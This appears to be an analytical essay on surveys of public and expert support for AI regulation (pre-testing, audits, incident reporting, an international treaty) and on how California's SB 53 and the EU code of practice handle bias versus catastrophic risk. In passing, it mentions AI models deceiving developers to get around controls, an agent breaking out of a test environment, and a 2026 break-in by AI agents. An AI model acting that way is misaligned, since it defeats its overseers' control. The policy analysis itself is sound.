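| Existing law already makes companies liable | 56% | 62% |
| Companies have no interest in harming their customers | 49% | 59% |
| Federal officials would gain too much power | 66% | 69% |
| **Favoured pre-testing at the end** | **81%** | **79%** |

Majorities found four of the five objections convincing in 2024 and all five convincing in 2025, but about four in five respondents backed pre-testing both times. In 2024, 66% found the warning about federal officials convincing and 81% favoured pre-testing, so at least 47% must have done both.

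Most people who found an objection convincing found it only "somewhat" convincing. In 2024, 26% called the warning about federal officials "very convincing", and the other four objections got between 15% and 18%. Two of the arguments in favour got 54% "very convincing". One described software that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and the other described health insurers whose software rejected valid claims. None of the objections described comparable victims. An opponent could have described a patient who died while a useful diagnostic tool waited for approval, which might have persuaded more people than a general point about innovation.

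Respondents also give up nothing by calling an argument convincing. At least 37% of the 2024 sample accepted both the first argument for pre-testing, that government should act before harm occurs, and the first argument against it, that government should wait for clear evidence.

Some of the final support was reluctant. In the 2024 sample, 70.5% rated pre-testing above 5 ("just tolerable") on the acceptability scale, but 80.5% then said they favoured it. At least a tenth of the sample therefore favoured a measure they found just tolerable or worse.

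Between the two surveys, support rose from 76% to 84% among Republicans and fell from 88% to 81% among Democrats, making Republicans the more supportive party. This may be because the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between. The program used different panels in the two years, which could also account for some of the change.

### Audits, training data and runaway AI

Support for audits was almost as high, at 77% in 2024 and 78% in 2025. Under this proposal, the government could audit decision-making programs already in use, or hire third parties to do it, and companies would have to fix any problems. These figures are much weaker evidence that support survives objections, because respondents saw no arguments about audits. They had just read ten arguments about pre-testing, and some of those also apply to audits, but none covered concerns such as what auditors might do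 with a company's trade secrets.

A proposal to make companies tell the government how they trained their AI is a better test, because respondents saw two arguments for it and two against. In 2025, 59% were convinced that disclosure would risk leaks of company data, and 66% were convinced that officials should have to persuade a judge before demanding such information. Even so, 74% favoured the proposal.

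In 2024 the Program for Public Consultation also tested support for an international treaty on large-scale AI, intended to prevent catastrophe. The treaty would set rules to ensure that people could always shut a system down, and an international agency would inspect countries' projects. After reading arguments for and against, 77% wanted the United States to work towards such a treaty, only slightly fewer than the 81% who supported pre-testing. So under this procedure too, the public doesn't seem to favour one community's agenda over the other's.

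Support for a treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision fell from 81% in 2024 to 74% in 2025, according to the Program for Public Consultation.

### How much did the arguments matter?

The program's survey doesn't show how counter-arguments affected support, because every respondent read the arguments for and against the proposal. Without a comparison group that skipped the arguments, we can't tell whether the counter-arguments lowered support to 81% from, say, 90%, or the arguments in favour raised it from, say, 75%.

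Comparing the Maryland surveys with ordinary polls gives a rough idea of how the arguments affected support for pre-testing. Among people who took a side in the Demand Progress survey, 86% wanted proof of safety before release. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found 71% for mandatory safety testing and 13% against, or 85% in favour among those who took a side. Almost everyone in the Maryland surveys took a side, and about 80% of them favoured pre-testing. The arguments may have lowered support by a few points, though the measures, samples and dates all differ.

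The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) offers a better comparison, from a January survey that asked the same 1,228 people twice about mandatory cybersecurity standards for companies developing advanced AI. At first, 68% supported the standards and 9% opposed them. The next question gave one argument for such requirements (protecting vital systems from adversaries like China) and one against (burdensome regulation that deters innovation), and asked which side people agreed with. The side in favor got 64% and the side against got 15%, so the lead shrank from 59 points to 49. Agreeing with a side isn't quite the same as supporting a policy, and people who have just given an answer tend to stand by it. But pre-testing could lose twice as much and still have a comfortable majority.

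The Maryland briefing probably helped the proposal. It began with AI's benefits, but later listed harms from existing AI programs and then made the comparison with drug testing. Few people want untested drugs, so that comparison steers people toward support. However, opponents disputed it in their first argument, and they also made the final argument, which was the objection that people found most convincing.

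Both samples came from opt-in panels. The 2025 survey had a response rate of 7.9% and took about 20 minutes, so people with little patience for policy arguments may be missing from it.

Respondents could also only accept or reject the proposal. Someone who preferred voluntary testing, but thought compulsory testing was better than nothing, could not say so.

### Choosing between two rules

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, published in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people compare. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States saw pairs of proposals like this one:

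| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulation would strengthen** | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| **Who would develop it** | government authorities | technology firms |
| **Where it would apply** | national level | international level |

They picked the proposal they preferred, then rated each one from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support").

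Somebody who picks Proposal 1 might care about safety, trust the government more than technology firms, or want national rules, and we can't tell which from one choice. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Because a computer drew the features at random, safety proposals were as likely as innovation proposals, across all the pairs, to come from a government or to apply internationally. If people choose safety proposals more often, the stated purpose must be the reason.

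Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 points. The gaps between government and company rules, and between international and national ones, were about 3 points each.

The 12 points understate the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. In those pairs, safety proposals won half the time by definition. If *p* is how often a safety proposal won against an innovation proposal, then 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56, which makes *p* about 0.61. That split of roughly 61% to 39% is a clear preference, but the margin is much smaller than the 86% to 9% by which Quinnipiac's respondents backed safety standards even if the standards slowed AI down.

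### Almost everything passes when people rate it

The ratings tell a different story from the choices. These figures, calculated from the paper's regression results, compare the most and least popular of the eight possible combinations:

| Combination | Average rating (1–7) | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, government, international | 4.81 | 59% |
| Innovation, technology firms, national | 4.46 | 41% |

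Even the least popular combination scored above 4, the neutral midpoint. A survey that asked about only one kind of rule could therefore find that the public leans in favour, whether it asked about national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation or international safety rules written by governments. It would not show that people prefer the international safety rules. Similarly, experts rated researcher access highly, but it placed fairly low when they had to choose a top ten.

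Support was also mild. Scores of 4.46 and 4.81 both fall between "neither support nor oppose" and "somewhat support". Earlier in the survey, the same people had averaged 5.28 on whether AI "requires regulation", higher than for any of the eight combinations. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because one scale measured agreement and the other support, but people seem to have favored regulation in general more than regulation with specific features.

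Choices, by contrast, can exaggerate weak preferences, because somebody who gives both proposals a 5 still has to pick one, and a tiny preference then counts as much as a strong one. Many people probably didn't have strong preferences, since respondents picked the first proposal 56% of the time. This order effect doesn't bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. About 39% of respondents failed a rather demanding attention check, but the results were much the same without them.

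The rating is the more useful answer for a legislator deciding whether the public would tolerate a rule, but it is a poor guide for choosing which of two rules to pass.

### Where the preference for safety weakens

The international average hides large differences. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, in how often people chose each kind of proposal. A minus sign means that they preferred the other option:

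| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 1 | 10 | −4 |

In China and India, the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's main text reports this only for China, but its supplementary results show that India also falls just short of statistical significance. Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Americans clearly favoured safety but were indifferent between national and international rules.

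The preference for safety was similar across uses of AI, at 12 points for the workplace, 12 for policing and 14 for war. People preferred government rules for policing and war but had no clear preference between governments and firms for the workplace.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elites, whom they defined as people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with people who had none of these. Among elites, the safety gap was 8.5 points smaller and the preference for government over firms 8.6 points larger. This could matter because most people who write AI rules belong to the elite by this definition.

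However, differences between countries may explain some of the gap. About 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample counted as having high incomes, compared with 13% or 14% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The elite group probably contains many Indian and Chinese respondents, and Chinese respondents, like the elite group, show weaker support for safety and stronger support for government. The published comparison pools all seven countries, so it can't separate the two explanations.

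The experiment doesn't measure how much innovation people would give up for safety either. "Strengthening innovation" was the purpose of a competing rule, and respondents weren't told how much a safety rule would reduce innovation.

### The rival option matters

The AI Policy Institute has used a simpler kind of choice, which pits one approach to regulation against another. Its January 2025 poll, conducted for the news site Transformer, had three such questions, and it asked similar ones in June 2026. Each cell gives the share for the first option, then the second:

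| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety mandates or no regulation | 73% to 7% | 78% to 8% |
| Safety mandates or a ban | 58% to 20% | 66% to 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 48% to 18% | 63% to 17% |

In 2025, "safety mandates" meant that companies could release their most advanced models only after a government board certified that they had accounted for extreme risks such as biological weapons. Ten times as many people chose this demanding rule as chose no regulation. But neither description mentioned drawbacks, and "no regulation" was an easy position to beat because it meant that developers would have no additional duties and users would be responsible for illegal use.

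Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* summarizes the poll as showing that the public would rather ban AI development than have no regulation. The ban in the question was narrower, covering only systems larger than existing ones, and only until research showed that they would be safe. It got 48%, with 34% unsure.

The institute changed its description of safety mandates between the two polls, so the higher figures in 2026 don't necessarily mean that opinion hardened.

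Support was lower in 2026 when the alternative was one that governments and companies actually propose. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The result on required review is probably the most useful in the poll, because the White House has chosen voluntary testing. Among voters under 35, support for required review was lower, at 50%.

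Changing the alternative offered to voters had its clearest effect in a question about data centres. When the choice was between a local ban and a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% the data centre. When the data centre's AI systems would be subject to guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% the data centre. A campaigner for a ban and a developer could therefore each accurately cite one of these results in their favour.

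### Delay, and losing to China

Several polls have included a trade-off, most often slower progress. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The question didn't specify a rule or a length of delay, so respondents could have had in mind anything from a week of extra testing to a decade of slower progress.

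The many Americans who think AI is developing too fast may not see slower progress as a drawback. Higher prices for products they use, or delays to new medical treatments, would be a harder test of their support. One of the Maryland objections was that companies would pass the costs of regulation on to consumers, but neither that objection nor any of these polls specified an amount.

Many Americans do seem to mind falling behind China, judging by Quinnipiac's figures on the importance of staying ahead. TIME reported that in a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over a race to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so someone worried about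 China could choose it without giving anything up.

The institute's January 2025 poll had the same weakness, because it presented both policy options as ways to keep the country's lead over China. Among respondents, 45% preferred export controls and security requirements, 25% preferred subsidies and less regulation, and 30% weren't sure.

In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 66% of respondents at first preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still wanted limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible. The lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17, three times the drop that followed the two-sided arguments about cybersecurity.

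That argument was one-sided, and the project's page advertises the result as evidence that the Chinese threat can soften support for restrictions. "Limits on AI development" is also vague, and someone who stops supporting limits might still want audits, which needn't slow a company down much. But the drop in support is the largest in any of these polls, and none of the Maryland program's five objections to pre-testing mentioned China. The 81% and 79% therefore don't show whether support for testing would survive the argument about China.

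## When two groups back the same measure, do they want the same thing?

About four in five Americans in the Maryland surveys favoured "pre-testing" AI, and 98% of the experts in the 2023 lab survey wanted labs to assess risks before deployment. The two measures cover different systems, so a company could do either one in full without doing any of the other. The Maryland tests are for software that decides who gets a loan, a job or food stamps. The experts' statement was about the "powerful models" of companies trying to build AGI.

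### Three measures, eight descriptions

The table compares what respondents read in the 2023 lab survey by Schuett and colleagues, the 2024 survey of risk measures by Uuk and colleagues, and the 2025 Maryland survey by the Program for Public Consultation:

| Measure | Systems covered | Who tests, or who gets the reports | Harms that count | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, 2023 | AGI labs' powerful models | The lab | Not specified | Not specified |
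| Testing, 2024 | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Not specified, but domain experts help | Foreseeable misuse, dangerous capabilities | Results "inform" the decision to deploy |
| Testing, Maryland | New programs that make important decisions about people | Government, or a third party it has verified | Lawbreaking, bad practice, weak privacy and security, bias | No approval for general use |
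| Audits, 2023 | Powerful models before release | A third party that the lab commissions | Not specified | Not specified |
| Audits, 2024 | Models above 10²⁵ operations, before release | Government or an independent third party | "Safety" | A judgement, or input to one |
| Audits, Maryland | Decision-making programs already in use | Government, or a third party it hires | Same as for testing | The company fixes the program and redistributes it |
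| Incident reporting, 2023 | Not specified | "Appropriate" state actors and other labs | Accidents and near misses | Not specified |
| Incident reporting, 2024 | Models above 10²⁵ operations | "Appropriate stakeholders such as select governments" | Concrete harms, near misses, security incidents | Not specified |

Maryland had no item on incident reporting.

The surveys define testing and audits differently. In the expert survey, a company can do the testing (a risk assessment) itself, an audit is an outside check, and both happen before release. In the Maryland survey, both are outside checks, but testing happens before release and an audit happens after. Maryland's testing is therefore closer to the experts' audit than to their risk assessment. Comparing "support for audits" between these surveys means comparing a check on unreleased models with a check on products that people already use.

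The surveys also differ in which systems would be tested. Uuk and colleagues selected them by the computing power used in training, while Maryland selected them by what the program does. A small firm's cheap software for screening tenants would face only the Maryland test. A frontier model that could help someone make a virus, but isn't used to decide on loans or jobs, would face only the experts' test. A frontier model that ranks job applicants would face both, and the two sets of testers would look for different things.

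Maryland's respondents had good reason to think about present harms. Their briefing mentioned loss of control but deferred such "long-term or hypothetical concerns" and turned to programs already in use. In 2024 the Program for Public Consultation dealt with large-scale AI in a separate treaty question, which covered emergency shutdown, hacking and misuse. The pre-test and the treaty have almost nothing in common except security against hacking.

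Other public consultations have the same ambiguity. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers predictive, decision-making algorithms rather than generative AI. Respondents in the Demand Progress poll said companies should prove that AI is safe just after answering a question about weapons and blackmail. A news report could describe both the event and the poll as evidence about "AI regulation".

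Only the Maryland items specified what happens to a system that fails testing. The 2023 survey covered pausing after the discovery of dangerous capabilities in a separate statement, and the 2024 survey included halting development in a separate measure on risk thresholds. An expert could therefore support testing without supporting any power to block a release.

### Four conditions for cross-agenda synergy

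For one measure to serve both the safety and the ethics communities, four things should hold:

1. **Same content.** Both groups have the same rule in mind, including the systems it covers, the harms it addresses and what follows from failure.
2. **An effect on both kinds of harm.** The rule reduces present harms and catastrophic risk.
3. **Support that survives costs.** Both groups still want it once they know what it costs, including what it takes away from their other aims.
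4. **Enough priority.** Both groups rank it high enough that somebody will pay for it.

If the first condition fails, high agreement rates in both groups don't show a consensus, because the groups are backing different rules. A measure could also meet the first three conditions and still make no progress because it is a low priority for everyone.

| Condition | Pre-deployment testing | Third-party audits | Incident reporting |
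|---|---|---|---|
| Same content | Fails across the surveys | Fails across the surveys | Open |
| Effect on both kinds of harm | Most experts expect it | Most experts expect it | Most experts expect it, though less for bias |
| Support that survives costs | Tested only for the present-harm version | Open | Open |
| Enough priority | Weak evidence | Fairly good evidence for safety experts, weaker for discrimination experts | Some evidence for both groups |

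The second row relies on the 2024 ratings, which are predictions about well-run measures and not evidence that the measures work.

Pre-deployment testing has the best evidence on trade-offs, but only for the version that looks for bias and privacy flaws. A voter who accepts a delay to loan software hasn't considered a delay to a model that might speed up drug research. The evidence that testing would reduce weapons risks comes from experts who rated a different version and didn't have to consider its drawbacks. Combining the two findings would wrongly treat them as evidence for a single measure. It is also doubtful that discrimination experts see testing as a priority, since six of the 14 put it in their top ten and picking at random would have produced about five.

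Audits did best when experts had to choose, but they are the most vaguely defined of the three measures. In the 2024 description, the auditor judges a model's "safety", so a biosecurity firm that had never examined a hiring decision could qualify. Maryland's audit item was clear about the harms, but respondents saw no arguments about the costs of audits.

Incident reporting is the measure on which the two groups come closest to wanting the same thing. "Concrete harms and near misses" can include both a wrongful arrest and an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment, and nobody has to decide in advance which is worse. According to Arnold and Toner, the same records would also help both groups because reports of harm from today's systems could reveal how more powerful ones might fail, if future systems share features with current ones. That is plausible for an agent that ignores its instructions,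 but less so for a lending model that learned from biased data. The surveys don't specify how serious an event must be before a company has to report it, which legislators would need to decide.

None of the surveys tests whether people would fund a measure. Choosing ten items from 27 doesn't show how respondents would divide a budget. A better question would ask them to split a fixed sum among, say, tests for weapons risks, tests for discrimination and an office that investigates incidents.

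### Is a shared instrument enough?

Arnold and Toner's argument suggests that the first condition is too strict. They looked for policies that both camps could support "each for their own reasons", which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. The camps would need to agree only on the institution. Arnold and Toner draw on accounting, where a public board oversees the private firms that audit listed companies. A similar board for AI could approve one auditor with expertise in discrimination and another with expertise in pathogens. Both auditors would need the same legal right to examine a company's model, and that right may be the hardest part to win.

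Sharing an institution could also save a lot of money. Suppose, using invented figures, that securing access, premises and staff costs $60 million a year, and that each kind of testing costs another $20 million. Two separate regimes would cost 2 × (60 + 20) = $160 million a year, while one regime with both kinds of test would cost 60 + 2 × 20 = $100 million. Both groups could want to save that $60 million without sharing each other's worries.

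But if the legislature provides only $80 million, the shared regime can run just one kind of test, and the two groups will again compete over which kind. Arnold and Toner described the federal agencies then leading on AI as typically underfunded.

On the opposing view, groups that agree only on a measure's name postpone their dispute until somebody drafts the rule and has to settle the tests, the budget and the thresholds. A seemingly technical choice, such as a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, leaves out most software used to decide on loans and benefits. The word "alignment" would cause similar trouble in an audit standard. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. They consider the two approaches complementary, but an auditor would need a different test for each.

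### Whose harms does California's SB 53 cover?

California's 2025 law on frontier AI is a good case for comparing these views because its supporters came from several camps. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups, along with Anthropic. It adds that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions after late amendments, so some of them may not have backed the final text.

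The law's testing and reporting duties depend mostly on its definition of "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a harm has to pass three hurdles to count:

- It must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion.
- It must arise from a single incident.
- A frontier model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

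A model that gives expert help with a pathogen that kills 60 people meets all three conditions. One of the cases that Maryland's respondents read about involved software that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. If a state agency did the same today with a frontier model, and 20,000 people lost $10,000 each, the total would be $200 million, a fifth of the amount required. Thousands of separate decisions may not count as a "single incident" either. The model would not have built a weapon or escaped control. The nearest item on the list is theft, but a mistaken accusation of fraud is not really theft, and agency staff would presumably have some oversight of the model.

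So the developer would almost certainly not have to assess this risk before release or report the harm afterwards. A larger loss wouldn't change that, because the case still wouldn't meet the third requirement. Discrimination in hiring or lending would be excluded for much the same reasons. The whistleblower protections are similarly narrow, covering employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). An engineer who found racial bias would have to rely on California's general protections for people who report lawbreaking.

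SB 53 does include some measures that serve people worried about present harms. Developers must give the public a way to contact them and publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, which would help a researcher check whether a company permits the model's use in hiring. The bill also plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, whose aims include AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". Of the 14 seats on the body that designs it, three go to labour organisations and three to groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The plan depends on the legislature funding it.

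The coalition may therefore have formed partly because the package offered different clauses to different members. That is a respectable way to pass a law, but it isn't cross-agenda synergy, because the clauses on testing and reporting still mainly serve one side.

### What the safety side lost in drafting

The safety community didn't get everything it wanted either. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's drafters made several changes to address opponents' concerns, dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to cases of actual harm. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, calls the result a weaker sequel to SB 1047.

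Large developers must describe their approach to using third parties and publish how far outsiders were involved in assessing each model, but they don't have to commission audits. A developer that truthfully reported no outside involvement would seem to comply. A bad test result doesn't block a release, although the developer must follow its own published framework. Nearly every expert surveyed in 2023 agreed that labs should commission audits, but a legislature sympathetic to the idea left them voluntary.

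The gap on incidents is just as wide. Both expert surveys included near misses, and 96% of the 2023 respondents wanted labs to report them. Under SB 53, theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. These limits probably explain why the law didn't cover the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents.

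SB 53 thus supports the view that drafting settles a bill's content, though the main fight seems to have been between the bill's supporters and industry groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups wanted amendments. Nothing in the committee's list of changes suggests that the bill ever covered discrimination, so the safety side didn't have to get it removed. The cuts were to audits and near-miss reporting, which specialists in both communities had favoured. This fits Arnold and Toner's argument that the two camps have a common opponent.

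SB 53 fits less well with the hope that a measure both groups back can take on more tests later. It requires an annual review of only its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review can recommend changes to which companies the law covers but has no mandate to reconsider which harms count. Adding discrimination would take another law, though that law might be easier to pass and run once a reporting office exists.

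### The EU quarrel over an appendix

In the EU, fundamental rights groups openly objected to how drafters had changed a measure they shared with other groups. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and a recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example. In March 2025, the third draft of the code of practice moved both to a list of risks that were optional to assess. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, attributes this to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk must result from a model's "high-impact capabilities".

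That reading affects the two agendas differently. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Expert help with a weapon may well require such a model, but a much weaker one can produce unfair decisions about job applicants. If a risk counts only when cutting-edge capabilities cause it, weapons stay on the list but discrimination tends to be excluded.

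Civil society groups that had taken part in the drafting made a related complaint in a joint letter published by CDT (2025). They wrote that the draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis" and was therefore unfit as a model for later technical standards. Their worry was reasonable, since engineers who turn a code into a standard are likely to start with the code's requirements.

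The final text partly met these objections. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must consider several types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society. But discrimination isn't one of the four risks that CSET lists as ones providers must always assess, so a company has to test for discrimination only if it first identifies it as a systemic risk of its own model. It's unclear whether the campaigners' objections led to the change.

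The European case is better evidence than SB 53 that a shared name can postpone a dispute between the two agendas. Legislators agreed on the term "systemic risk", with discrimination as an example, and left the drafters of the code to decide what companies must assess. Those who think a shared instrument is enough can reply that discrimination at least falls within a working regime. Since the Act's preamble already names it, a revised code could presumably make assessing it compulsory without changing the Act.

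### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Roytburg and Miller call the complaint that talk of extinction diverts attention and money from present harms the "distraction argument". It is also an objection to joint campaigns. If it's right, the ethics community could lose attention and money for its own work by helping to promote a safety measure, even if the measure itself is harmless.

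Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of this argument about public attention. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much impact each would have.

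The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently lower their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). In the third, larger experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, easily small enough to be due to chance. The title therefore slightly overstates the results, but a few headlines seem unlikely to have a large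 and reliable distraction effect.

These results measure concern, not support for governance measures. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, about support for AI governance and policies, but the paper itself reports effects only on capability, likelihood and impact. Somebody can become more worried about catastrophe, stay just as worried about bias, and still change their mind about which of the two a regulator should tackle first. Rating scales don't measure this change, because a participant can give both harms a ten. Showing people five headlines in one sitting also can't establish how years of news coverage affect them.

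The distraction argument is also about institutions, and a survey experiment on individuals can't test that part of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, interprets the findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, Californians may be as worried about biased software as ever, but the AI incident reporting system their state set up under SB 53 isn't designed to record such bias.
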